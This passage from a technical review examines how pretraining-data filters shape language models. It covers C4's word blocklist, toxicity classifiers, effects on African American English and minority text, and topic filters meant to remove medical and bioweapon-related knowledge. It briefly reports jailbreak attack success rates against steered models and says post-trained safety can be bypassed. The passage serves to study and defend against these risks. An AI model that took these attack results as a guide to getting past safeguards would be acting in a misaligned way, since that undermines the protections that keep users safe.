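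On the same 491 pages, Perspective API with a cutoff of 0.4 had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51, so it missed about half of the toxic pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier used a cutoff of 0.8, which flags less text. Their removal rates of about 0.1% are therefore probably low partly because Perspective API missed much of the harmful text.

HateBERT did worse in a larger test that used the prompt's labels as the right answers, with a recall of 0.29 even at a cutoff of 0.05. Many of the pages it missed were of kinds it was never meant to find, because its developers trained it to detect abusive language and the test also covered pornography, misinformation, illegal activity and self-harm. Stranisci and colleagues used HateBERT's default cutoff, which may be why it flagged only 0.1% or 0.2% of the sentences about men and women.

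## Training experiments: models trained on text filtered for toxicity

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether the word list makes a model worse, with one model trained on C4.EN and another on C4.EN.NOBLOCKLIST. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues ran a very similar experiment, training models on their own copy of C4 with and without filtering by the same word list.

### Training with and without the word list

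Longpre and colleagues began with a copy of C4 that had gone through every cleaning rule except the word list, and removed near-duplicate documents. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on this text. They then deleted every document containing a word on the Shutterstock list and trained a second model of the same design on the rest. They did the same with the Pile. The list removed 21.4% of the data from C4, almost the same as the share of tokens it removed in the public versions, and 29.3% from the Pile.

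Both models trained for the same number of steps, about 185 billion tokens each, but the text filtered with the blocklist was less varied.

The researchers tested how well each model detected toxicity and how often it produced toxic text. To test detection, they trained each model further on labeled examples from three datasets. The detection score is the chance, in percent, that the model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50. To test output, they had each model continue each prompt 25 times and counted the prompts that led to at least one continuation with a Perspective API toxicity score of 0.5 or higher. A separate test used prompts about gender, race and religion and measured the average share of toxic continuations.

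| Measure | C4, no list | C4, list | Pile, no list | Pile, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 89.7 |
| Detection: ToxiGen | 91.1 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| Detection: DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 88.7 | 86.3 |
| Detection: DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 | 81.8 | 84.1 | 82.4 |
| Toxic output, toxic prompts | 84.6 | 74.7 | 88.9 | 76.1 |
| Toxic output, harmless prompts | 41.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 33.6 |
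| Toxic output, identity prompts | 3.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

Filtering the training data with the word list made the models less toxic and slightly worse at recognizing toxicity. On average, the three scores for toxic output fell by 25.6% on C4 and 28.0% on the Pile, and the four scores for detecting toxicity fell by 1.8% and 1.6%, respectively.

The rates for toxic and harmless prompts look high because a prompt counts if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation of a harmless prompt had the same chance q of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be 1 − (1 − q)²⁵. A score of 41.8% would then correspond to a q of about 2.1%, and 31.8% to about 1.5%, so the list would have prevented a little over a quarter of the toxic continuations.

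The separate detection scores are less reliable, because Longpre and colleagues trained only one model on each version of the text. They also published two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, one with the toxicity filters and one with the quality filters. The two sets differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames and 1.6 points on round 3 of DynaHate, about as much as the list's apparent effect on those tests. The average drop is probably real, though, because all eight detection scores fell, and detection also got steadily worse as the researchers filtered C4 more strictly with a classifier.

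The score fell least on ToxiGen, which contains subtle attacks on minorities. This might be because a word list mostly removes explicit text. But the strictest classifier setting also lowered the score by less than a point, so the test may be insensitive to filtering.

The experiment does not measure the list's effect on T5's vocabulary, which Dodge and colleagues noted. Longpre and colleagues used this 32,000-piece vocabulary for all their models, so "sex" was split into "s" and "ex" even for the models trained without the list. A model might learn slightly more from the restored pages if its vocabulary were built from unfiltered text.

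The published results for the word-list models show that the list changes a model's behavior, but they do not test the more specific prediction by Dodge and colleagues that models will perform poorly on text from and about minorities. The results include no question-answering scores and no tests on African American English (AAE), sexual health or writing about gay people.

### The word list compared with a toxicity classifier

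Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 with Perspective API at five cutoffs, removing every document that scored above the cutoff. The table gives average percentage changes from the model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Filter | Data kept | Toxicity detection | Toxic output | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 | Not reported |
| Classifier, cutoff 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
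| Classifier, cutoff 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Classifier, cutoff 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Classifier, cutoff 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Classifier, cutoff 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

The word list removed about 1.5 times as much text as the classifier for a similar reduction in toxic output. On C4, the list removed 21.4% of the data for a reduction of 25.6%, while the classifier with a cutoff of 0.7 removed 14.2% for a reduction of 23.8%. On the Pile, the list removed 29.3% for a reduction of 28.0%, while the classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 removed 19.3% for a reduction of 26.7%. Both methods reduced the models' ability to detect toxicity by about the same amount.

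This comparison favors the classifier, because Perspective API both filtered the training text and scored the models' output. A model trained on text that Perspective API scored as low in toxicity should produce output that also gets low scores. Human ratings of the output would make the comparison fairer.

To test question answering, Longpre and colleagues trained each model on one popular set of questions and tested it on many others. Stricter toxicity filtering lowered the average score. With a cutoff of 0.5, scores fell by 4.2% on questions based on Wikipedia and 3.3% on biomedical questions, but by only 0.1% on questions designed to be especially tricky. They point out that the loss may come from having less training data, whatever the removed text was about.

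Their quality filter gives some reason to doubt that explanation. It kept 73% of C4, slightly less than the toxicity classifier with a cutoff of 0.5, and raised the average question-answering score by 1.2%. But the text it removed was presumably less useful, and removing it could have made up for the smaller quantity. The experiment had no control that deleted the same amount of text at random, which would have separated the two effects.

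The quality filter also raised the models' toxic output by 7% to 11%. Removing the least toxic 8% of C4 raised toxic output by 15.6%, and improved toxicity detection by 1.4% and question answering by 1.7%. Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize toxicity detection during pretraining, since they can reduce toxic output later by other means.

### Loss on text by and about minority groups

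The best evidence on minority groups comes from an older experiment with a classifier. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three subsets of it, each containing only documents below a given Perspective API score. Their copy of C4 had already been filtered with the word list, so they measured the effect of adding the classifier as a second filter.

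Their main measure was loss, the average surprise per token when a model reads a text:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Documents kept | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text | LAMBADA accuracy | Toxic output, harmless prompts |
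|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, no second filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% | 44% |
| Cutoff 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% | 28% |
| Cutoff 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% | 20% |
| Cutoff 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% | 17% |
| 417 million, no second filter | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 41.9% | Not reported |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. "Toxic output" again means at least one toxic continuation in 25.

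The mildest filter cut toxic output by more than a third and barely changed the loss on clean text. The loss on the most toxic text rose by 0.54, which raises perplexity by about 70%. The strictest filter raised perplexity by 19% on the least toxic text and made it about 2.5 times as high on the most toxic text. Welbl and colleagues compare this model to one about a third of its size, but it predicted clean text better than the smaller model did and toxic text much worse.

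A developer may want a higher loss on abusive text, but filtering also raised the loss unevenly on text that was not chosen for being toxic. The researchers used Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds, along with tweets that the classifier built by Blodgett and colleagues had labeled as AAE or White-aligned. The loss rose more on sentences about actresses than on those about male actors, more on sentences about minority ethnic groups than on those about European Americans, and more on AAE tweets than on White-aligned ones.

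The gender gap appeared only with the second filter. Without it, the loss was almost identical for women (3.414) and men (3.412). The original model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about the other three ethnic groups, yet filtering affected the sentences about Hispanic Americans most. AAE tweets were already harder to predict than White-aligned tweets, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77, or a perplexity of about 252 compared with 118.

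Readers rated 98% of the original model's continuations as comprehensible, and 97% of those from the most strictly filtered model. The prompts were general web text, though, so these ratings do not measure how well the models continued African American English (AAE). When the researchers used AAE tweets as prompts, people rated only the toxicity of the continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for AAE tweets and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned tweets. With 100 samples per model and dialect, the difference between the dialects could easily be due to chance.

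People also agreed that filtering reduced toxicity overall, but Perspective API's ratings became less reliable as the models improved. After strong filtering, most of the continuations it rated as very likely toxic were false alarms. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the original model to 30.2% for the most strictly filtered one. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear.

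Welbl and colleagues reduced toxicity more by filtering the model's output than by filtering its training data. They had the original model write up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to choose an acceptable one. This cut toxic output on harmless prompts from 44% to 5%, compared with 17% for the strictest training filter. The model also keeps what it learned from toxic text, which helps if it will be used for moderation too. However, generating extra continuations takes more computation, and anyone who obtains the model can run it without the classifier.

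Output filters can also be biased in ways that loss hardly registers, as the researchers prove. Suppose a filter accepts each text x with a probability c(x) of at least ε, and the model tries again after each rejection. If p(x) is the model's original probability of writing x, its new probability is

q(x) = p(x) × c(x) / Z

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. Since Z is at most 1, q(x) is at least ε × p(x), and the loss per token can rise by at most −(ln ε)/n. For a text of 100 tokens and an ε of 0.01, that is 0.046. A filter could therefore reject 99 of every 100 texts about women and raise the loss on them by less than 0.05. Welbl and colleagues warn that a similar problem applies to training filters. A large gap in loss is good evidence of bias, but a small one does not rule it out.

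### Reducing toxicity in a finished model

Critics of blocklists sometimes cite larger effects from *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021). The researchers applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium, a finished model with about 350 million parameters, rather than filtering pretraining data. The methods were further training on harmless comments; PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text; GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model; and picking the least toxic of ten outputs.

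With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". To compare dialects, Xu and colleagues used White-aligned tweets paired with equivalents in African American English (AAE), so differences in topic are unlikely to explain the gap in perplexity. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE versions, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased the strength of GeDi.

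The ratio of 400 comes from an extreme setting. GeDi's normal setting produced nearly infinite perplexities, and the researchers used a much weaker one for their main comparison. They also had crowdworkers judge how each model continued the first halves of 50 White-aligned and 50 AAE tweets. The crowdworkers found the adjusted models less toxic than the original but usually less fluent, and worse at keeping to the topic, especially after AAE prompts.

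Xu and colleagues blame the labeled comments used in all four methods. People unfamiliar with AAE tend to mislabel it as toxic, and many hateful comments mention the group they attack, so a classifier learns to associate both AAE and identity words with toxicity. A word list isn't trained on labeled comments, but it can produce a similar association if the listed words are common in ordinary AAE. Some of the rise in perplexity is unrelated to toxicity and comes from training on website comments but testing on tweets.

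The numbers are therefore weak evidence of how much harm a pretraining filter does, because adjusting every word as a model writes is a much more direct intervention than removing some pages from its training text. In the experiment by Welbl and colleagues, even the strictest training filter raised perplexity on the most toxic text by a factor of only about 2.5.

### Adding toxic text to pretraining

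These experiments mostly tested models straight after pretraining. By 2025, developers usually trained a model further before release, a step called post-training, to make it follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. A model pretrained on more toxic text may be easier to correct at this stage.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a constant amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. For each mixture, they trained two models with different random starting points.

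Before any correction, the models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic but also better at detecting toxicity. Their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. These differences are small and guessing would score 25%, so the scores are weak evidence of whether toxic text helps or harms general ability.

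After correction, the models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none. The table compares models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%, the best proportion in most of the tests. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the correction damaged ordinary language ability more.

| Correction | 4chan share | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
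|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Medium steering | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Preference training | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Preference training teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Its results are the most relevant to practice because it is a common part of post-training. Steering finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way as the model writes. The advantage of including 4chan text in training is less consistent under steering. Where loss is similar, at 2.88 and 2.85, the model with 4chan text did much better on one set of prompts and slightly worse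 on the other.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. The researchers measure the entanglement of a concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j

where each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. When a rare concept is entangled with a common one, pushing against the first also disturbs the second. In tiny models with 12 sequences to represent in four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare sequence fell as the researchers added more examples of it.

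It is less clear that the same thing happened in Olmo-1B. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity were about one percentage point better on average at spotting toxic text when the model had been trained with 25% 4chan posts, although classifiers reading a few parts of the model improved more. The 50 vocabulary entries closest to each model's toxicity direction included "Sex", "Gay" and "rapper" for the model trained only on C4, and "stupid", "Jew" and "Jews" for the model trained with 4chan posts. Neither model seems to have cleanly separated abusive language from words for the people it targets.

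The researchers also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% of the time against the model trained on 10% 4chan text. With 200 prompts, a gap this size could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their claim of a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic data, because they tested one small model and one source of toxic text, 4chan. Their experiment also does not show what would happen if C4's builders restored the pages that the word list removed, because those pages include pornography, medical articles and court rulings, and only some of them resemble 4chan. The experiment does show that a filter's effect on a model before post-training can be the opposite of its effect afterward.

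### Rewriting harmful pages instead of deleting them

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite, that safety should begin with the pretraining data. In their view, post-training often only hides what a model has learned, so a determined user can still bring it out. They trained a safety classifier on 10,000 examples labeled by GPT-4 and used it to filter 600 billion tokens of web text. Unlike C4's builders, they also tried to keep the information in harmful pages by having a language model rewrite those pages with explanations and warnings.

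The training of SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, combined filtering with examples of polite refusals, moral lessons, and tags marking harmful passages so that the model could avoid similar text when writing. SafeLM gave harmful answers to 8.4% of attacks, compared with 38.8% for the model without these measures. Scores on standard language tests did not fall, but SafeLM refused somewhat more harmless requests. These figures are for all the measures together, so they do not measure the effect of filtering alone.

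Rewriting can also lose information. In one example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, was rewritten so that a parent explains the picture to a child. The excerpt Maini and colleagues print teaches that lynching was wrong but omits the date and place. A word list would have deleted the original page if it contained a listed word and otherwise kept it unchanged.

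Developers can also add helpful text without removing anything. *Alignment Pretraining*, the 2026 study of text about AI systems, did this with synthetic documents. It reports only a marginal effect on general abilities and says the method does not obviously require filtering the rest of the data for the same purpose. The documents were about how AI systems behave, not toxicity, so the result does not show that added text could replace a filter for slurs or pornography.

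### From classifiers to word lists

In the experiment by Longpre and colleagues, the word list and the classifier both reduced toxic output and made models slightly worse at detecting toxicity. This is a reason to expect the two filters to have similar general effects. If question answering follows the same pattern, the word list would lower performance by about 2%, as the classifier did when it removed a similar amount of text. This is a guess, because the two filters remove different pages.

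Results about particular groups apply less well to word lists. Welbl and colleagues found that 27.9% of AAE tweets scored above 0.5 on Perspective API, compared with 15.4% of White-aligned tweets, a ratio of about 1.8. The word list removed pages labeled AAE from C4 at nearly seven times the rate of White-aligned pages. Tweets and web pages are very different, but the list may well be more biased against AAE than the classifier is.

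The list removed much less of C4 than the strictest classifier filter, which left only 22% of the documents. AAE was also very rare before filtering. Judging by figures from Dodge and colleagues, the list cut AAE's share of documents from about 0.11% to 0.07%, which might have little effect on a model trained on so few AAE examples either way. The high removal rate for AAE is therefore not evidence of a large effect on the model, nor does the absence of a measured effect show that the list is harmless.

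A direct test would not take much computing power. Li and colleagues trained each of their models on 20 to 26 billion tokens in less than 12 hours, using 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Researchers could draw 20 billion tokens at random from each public version of C4 and train three models on each sample, with different random starting points. The six runs would take fewer than 1,200 chip-hours. Every model would train on the same amount of text without repetition, so quantity could not explain a difference in scores. The repeated runs would show how much scores vary by chance.

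The vocabulary should come from unfiltered text, so that words on the list are not split unnecessarily. Before training, the researchers would set aside pages about sexual health, court rulings, writing about same-sex relationships and verified examples of AAE. They could then compare the models' losses on each kind of text and test whether the models answer questions about it correctly. Repeating the tests after post-training would show whether any disadvantage lasts.

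## Training experiments: models trained without medical or biological text

A toxicity filter is meant to remove a way of writing, which can occur in text on any subject. Some researchers have instead filtered out a whole subject, mainly to test whether developers can keep a model from learning about biological weapons. Their experiments show how much text a filter has to remove before a model loses its knowledge of a subject, and how much this also reduces its knowledge of related subjects. The results are somewhat relevant to C4, because Dodge and colleagues found that its word list had removed some medical pages.

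### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models that know little medicine without reducing their knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models of the size they could train would not have learned the dangerous knowledge itself. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb.

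The definition of medicine is based on the exams used to test the models. It covers symptoms, diagnosis, treatment, human physiology, virology and neurology, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or childcare.

The experiments compared two kinds of filter. A document filter deletes every page that a classifier judges to be medical. A token filter judges each token in context and filters only the medical ones, by either loss masking or removal. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the sentences readable, but the model may still learn something about medical words from reading them.

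The argument for filtering tokens rather than whole pages is that medical text is scattered across the web, often mixed with other text. The document classifier labeled 18% of pages as medical, but only half the tokens on those pages were medical, so deleting the pages also deletes a lot of unrelated text. Only about 23% of all pages had no medical tokens, so nearly 60% of all pages contained some medical text but would be kept by the document filter.

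### How the tokens were labeled

A word list would label many tokens wrongly, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or to malicious software. Rathi and Radford needed labels that took context into account, but no large collection of them existed.

They made their own with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. They used an existing one with about 16,000 features, built for Google's model Gemma 2 9B, and proceeded as follows:

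1. One language model wrote a short description of what each feature responds to, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After Rathi and Radford dropped the features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
2. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it very strongly, at four or more standard deviations above their average.
3. A token next to a medical one also counts if at least one of the features responds to it at all. The program repeats this step until it finds no more tokens.

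The third step catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

Running a model of this size over the entire corpus would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford trained a much smaller classifier on the labels. This classifier uses the words on both sides of a token. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages not used in training, and the document classifier reached 0.941. These scores measure agreement with labels that other models produced, not with a doctor's judgment.

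### How much medicine the models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text, then measured their loss on medical research articles. To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted them into computing power. For models trained on unfiltered text, loss falls with compute C roughly as

L = k × C^(−α)

where k and α are constants estimated from the models. The formula gives the compute that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss as a filtered one. Dividing the filtered model's actual compute by this number gives the slowdown, which works out as

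slowdown = (L_filtered / L_unfiltered)^(1/α)

where both losses are for models trained with the same compute. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with the document filter and more than 7,000 with token removal.

These slowdowns look more extreme than the losses they are calculated from because α is small. If α were 0.05, for instance, a loss 19% higher than the unfiltered model's would count as a 30-fold slowdown, and a loss 56% higher would count as a 7,000-fold slowdown.

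Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with the document filter therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With token removal, it did only as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The smallest model in the main experiment had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to rest on extrapolating beyond the models they trained. The gap between the two filters is too wide for this to change the conclusion that token removal did much more to reduce the model's ability to predict medical text.

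Both slowdowns increased with model size. On medicine, larger models trained on filtered text fell further behind their counterparts trained on unfiltered text.

The largest models were also tested on two sets of medical exam questions, and those trained on filtered text scored close to chance. A language model also rated free-form answers to ordinary health questions, and it scored those from the token-filtered models at least ten times less correct than those from the unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering reduced the quality of these free-form answers less than token filtering did.

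The filtered models could still recognize medical text. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity separated medical tokens from others almost as well as they did with the unfiltered model. In the toxicity experiments, by contrast, filtering made models worse at detecting toxic text. Rathi and Radford explain that a model can identify medical text by its unfamiliar words, while toxic text is mostly made of familiar ones. Distinguishing between areas of medicine was harder, and models trained with token filtering had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease.

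### Damage to biology and other subjects

A filter meant to remove medical text should harm a model's knowledge of biology first, because the two subjects share so much vocabulary. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. When the two filters reduced medical performance equally, the token filter reduced biology performance less. In their largest models, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and did not affect scores on questions about other sciences or the humanities.

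Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical filtering as a baseline for a different method and reported results by subject. Their document filter removed pages, starting with the most medical, until 20% of the corpus was gone. Their token filter removed 15% of tokens, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised the models' loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with a model trained on unfiltered text.

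| Parameters | Filter | General questions | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 113 million | Token | +0.16 | +0.80 | +2.39 |
| 224 million | Document | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 |
| 224 million | Token | −0.05 | +0.61 | +2.47 |
| 521 million | Document | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
| 521 million | Token | +0.12 | +0.72 | +2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | Document | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
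| 1.03 billion | Token | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |

General knowledge barely changed. Knowledge of biology fell in every case, by 24% to 35% as much as knowledge of medicine. This proportion was almost the same for both filters, so the token filter was no more selective than the document filter here. It reduced knowledge of both subjects more. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the filters at equal damage to medicine. A document filter strict enough to match the token filter's effect on medicine might harm biology more than the token filter does.

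The damage to biology looks worse when models are tested on predicting research text than on answering questions. Glarou and Jaggi meant to remove medicine and keep biology, but in the 113-million-parameter models, document filtering raised the loss on biology paper abstracts 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as the loss on medical articles. Research abstracts use many specialized terms, and many of the pages that explain those terms may have scored high enough on the medical classifier to be among the deleted 20%.

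Glarou and Jaggi trained one model per setting, so small differences in the table could be due to chance, but all eight models became somewhat worse at biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether filtering one domain can have substantial unintended effects on abilities in another. For medicine and biology, in models of up to about a billion parameters, the training experiments suggest that filtering has a moderate effect on the most closely related subject and almost none on less related ones.

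### Filters that miss some of the text

Every real filter makes mistakes, and Rathi and Radford tested how much they matter by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. If a classifier has accuracy a and a share r of its labels are flipped, its error rate becomes

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The best classifier in these experiments had an accuracy of 0.89, so its error rate was already 11%. Flipping 10% of the labels raises it to about 19%. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors made less and less difference. A model can evidently learn a lot of medicine from a small amount of leftover medical text.

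Rathi and Radford point to an earlier example of the same thing. GPT-2 learned basic French from short French passages in some of the English pages it was trained on.

A stricter cutoff can make up for a poor classifier by removing nearly all of the medical text, though it also removes a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains, but the strictest filters lowered performance on everything.

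Filtering was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through training instead of at the beginning. The models kept much of what they had learned from medical text before filtering began.

### A keyword list for dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* comes closer to an ordinary blocklist because its filter begins with one. The researchers wanted a model that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons and would not easily acquire it if users trained it further. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers on sensitive topics and then check that each term was relevant on its own. They kept a term only if at least 40% of the papers containing it were on sensitive topics. The final list has 6,178 entries, about 15 times as many as the Shutterstock list.

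In the full pipeline, documents with fewer than two listed terms passed without further checks, and these made up 91.58% of the 410 million pretraining documents. A trained classifier determined which of the remaining 34.5 million or so (8.42%) to remove. The researchers used the same method to filter the text for a shorter final stage of training, which included many scientific papers.

How many of the matching documents the classifier removed depended on its cutoff:

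| Training stage | Matched the list | Removed, cutoff 0.0105 | Removed, cutoff 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.42% | Not reported | 0.94% |
| Final stage | 9.36% | 4.96% | 2.02% |

The lower cutoff is very cautious, since it removes even documents that the classifier scores just over 0.01 out of 1. Even at that cutoff, the classifier kept nearly half of the final-stage documents that matched the blocklist. With a cutoff of 0.5, it removed only 11% of the matching pretraining documents.

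If the classifier is right, about nine in ten of the web pages that matched the list were not about the targeted topics. The researchers got a similar result when they had a large language model judge about 75,000 web pages that matched the list, and it put 11.4% of them in the targeted category. The two figures are not independent, because the researchers trained the classifier partly on those judgments.

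On a test set made up mostly of biology papers and rewritten versions of them, the list had a precision of 58% and a recall of 98%. Precision was much higher than on the web because sensitive papers made up more than 40% of the test set. Given these figures, the list must also have matched about 53% of the harmless documents, so used alone it would delete roughly half of the ordinary biology papers in a similar collection.

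The false positives have little to do with weapons. Even at the classifier's cautious cutoff, the filter removed a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a forum thread about protecting software from reverse engineering.

Developers of models trained on biological sequences can more easily choose what to exclude, because the sequences have labels that ordinary prose lacks. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that keywords can't separate hazardous biology from benign biology, because the two share vocabulary and concepts. It proposes keeping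 the hazardous sentences and putting a special marker in front of them during training, so the model can learn to refuse questions about them without losing related harmless material.

### Models trained with the keyword list alone

*Deep Ignorance* also reports some training runs that skipped the classifier and used data from which every document with two or more listed terms had been deleted. Every model in the paper had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Some of the remaining documents were repeated to make up for text removed by filtering, so all the models received the same amount of training.

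The scores in the table are percentages. The first two score columns are for questions about the targeted biology, first with the answer choices in the prompt and then without them. Guessing would score 25 on both. The last column is the average of four general tests, including MMLU and LAMBADA.

| Pretraining filter | Final-stage filter | Targeted biology, choices shown | Targeted biology, no choices | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
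|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 56.0 |
| List | List | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 55.5 |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 48.9 | 56.2 |

Filtering with the blocklist alone in both stages reduced the model's score on questions about the targeted biology to the level of guessing when it wasn't shown the answer choices. Its average score on general benchmarks fell by only half a point. Its MMLU score fell by 1.7 points, and some of that drop may come from MMLU's questions on biology and virology.

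Filtering with both the blocklist and the classifier removed about as much of the targeted knowledge as the blocklist alone, and the models whose final-stage data was filtered this way did better on the general tests. In that stage, the researchers replaced the deleted documents with others that matched the list but passed the classifier, so these models were trained on more harmless science.

With only one model per combination, none of the small differences is reliable. LAMBADA scores vary by seven points, although the benchmark tests predicting the last word of a passage, which has no obvious connection to filtering out technical biology. This suggests that chance, or a side effect of changing the mix of documents, can easily outweigh a half-point difference in the average.

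The effect of filtering on harmless biology knowledge is less clear than its effect on general knowledge. The researchers also tested their models on high-school and college biology, but their finding of no degradation covers only unrelated abilities. They admit that their filters probably have high false-positive rates and may affect the models in ways that standard tests miss.

Building and running the whole pipeline, including the classifier that screened the matching documents, took less than 1% as much computation as training a model. C4's builders did not have the language models that produced the labels for this classifier, but a developer who uses a word list today could add a similar second stage for little money.

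### What deliberate removal suggests about accidental removal

None of these experiments used the Shutterstock list, so applying them to C4 is a matter of inference.

A word blocklist seems unlikely to wipe out a model's medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford had to remove all the medical text their classifier could find to reduce a model to guessing on medical exams. A page about diabetes or dentistry is unlikely to contain any of the words on the Shutterstock list, which are mostly sexual. The share of medical pages the list removes is unknown, but it would have to be very high to produce a similar effect.

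If a filter removes a share r of the pages on a topic, a developer needs 1/(1 − r) times as much raw text to end up with the original number of pages. At 7%, the rate for C4 as a whole, that is 1.08 times as much. At 29%, the higher of the two hypothetical rates given earlier for medical pages, it is 1.4 times. At 95%, it is 20 times.

A removal rate near 95% is plausible only for topics whose normal vocabulary is on the list. Almost any long page about safer sex or sexually transmitted infections will use the word "sex" in the middle of a sentence. The pages that survive are likely to be short, euphemistic or about something else. A model trained on the filtered text might learn much less about contraception than about blood pressure.

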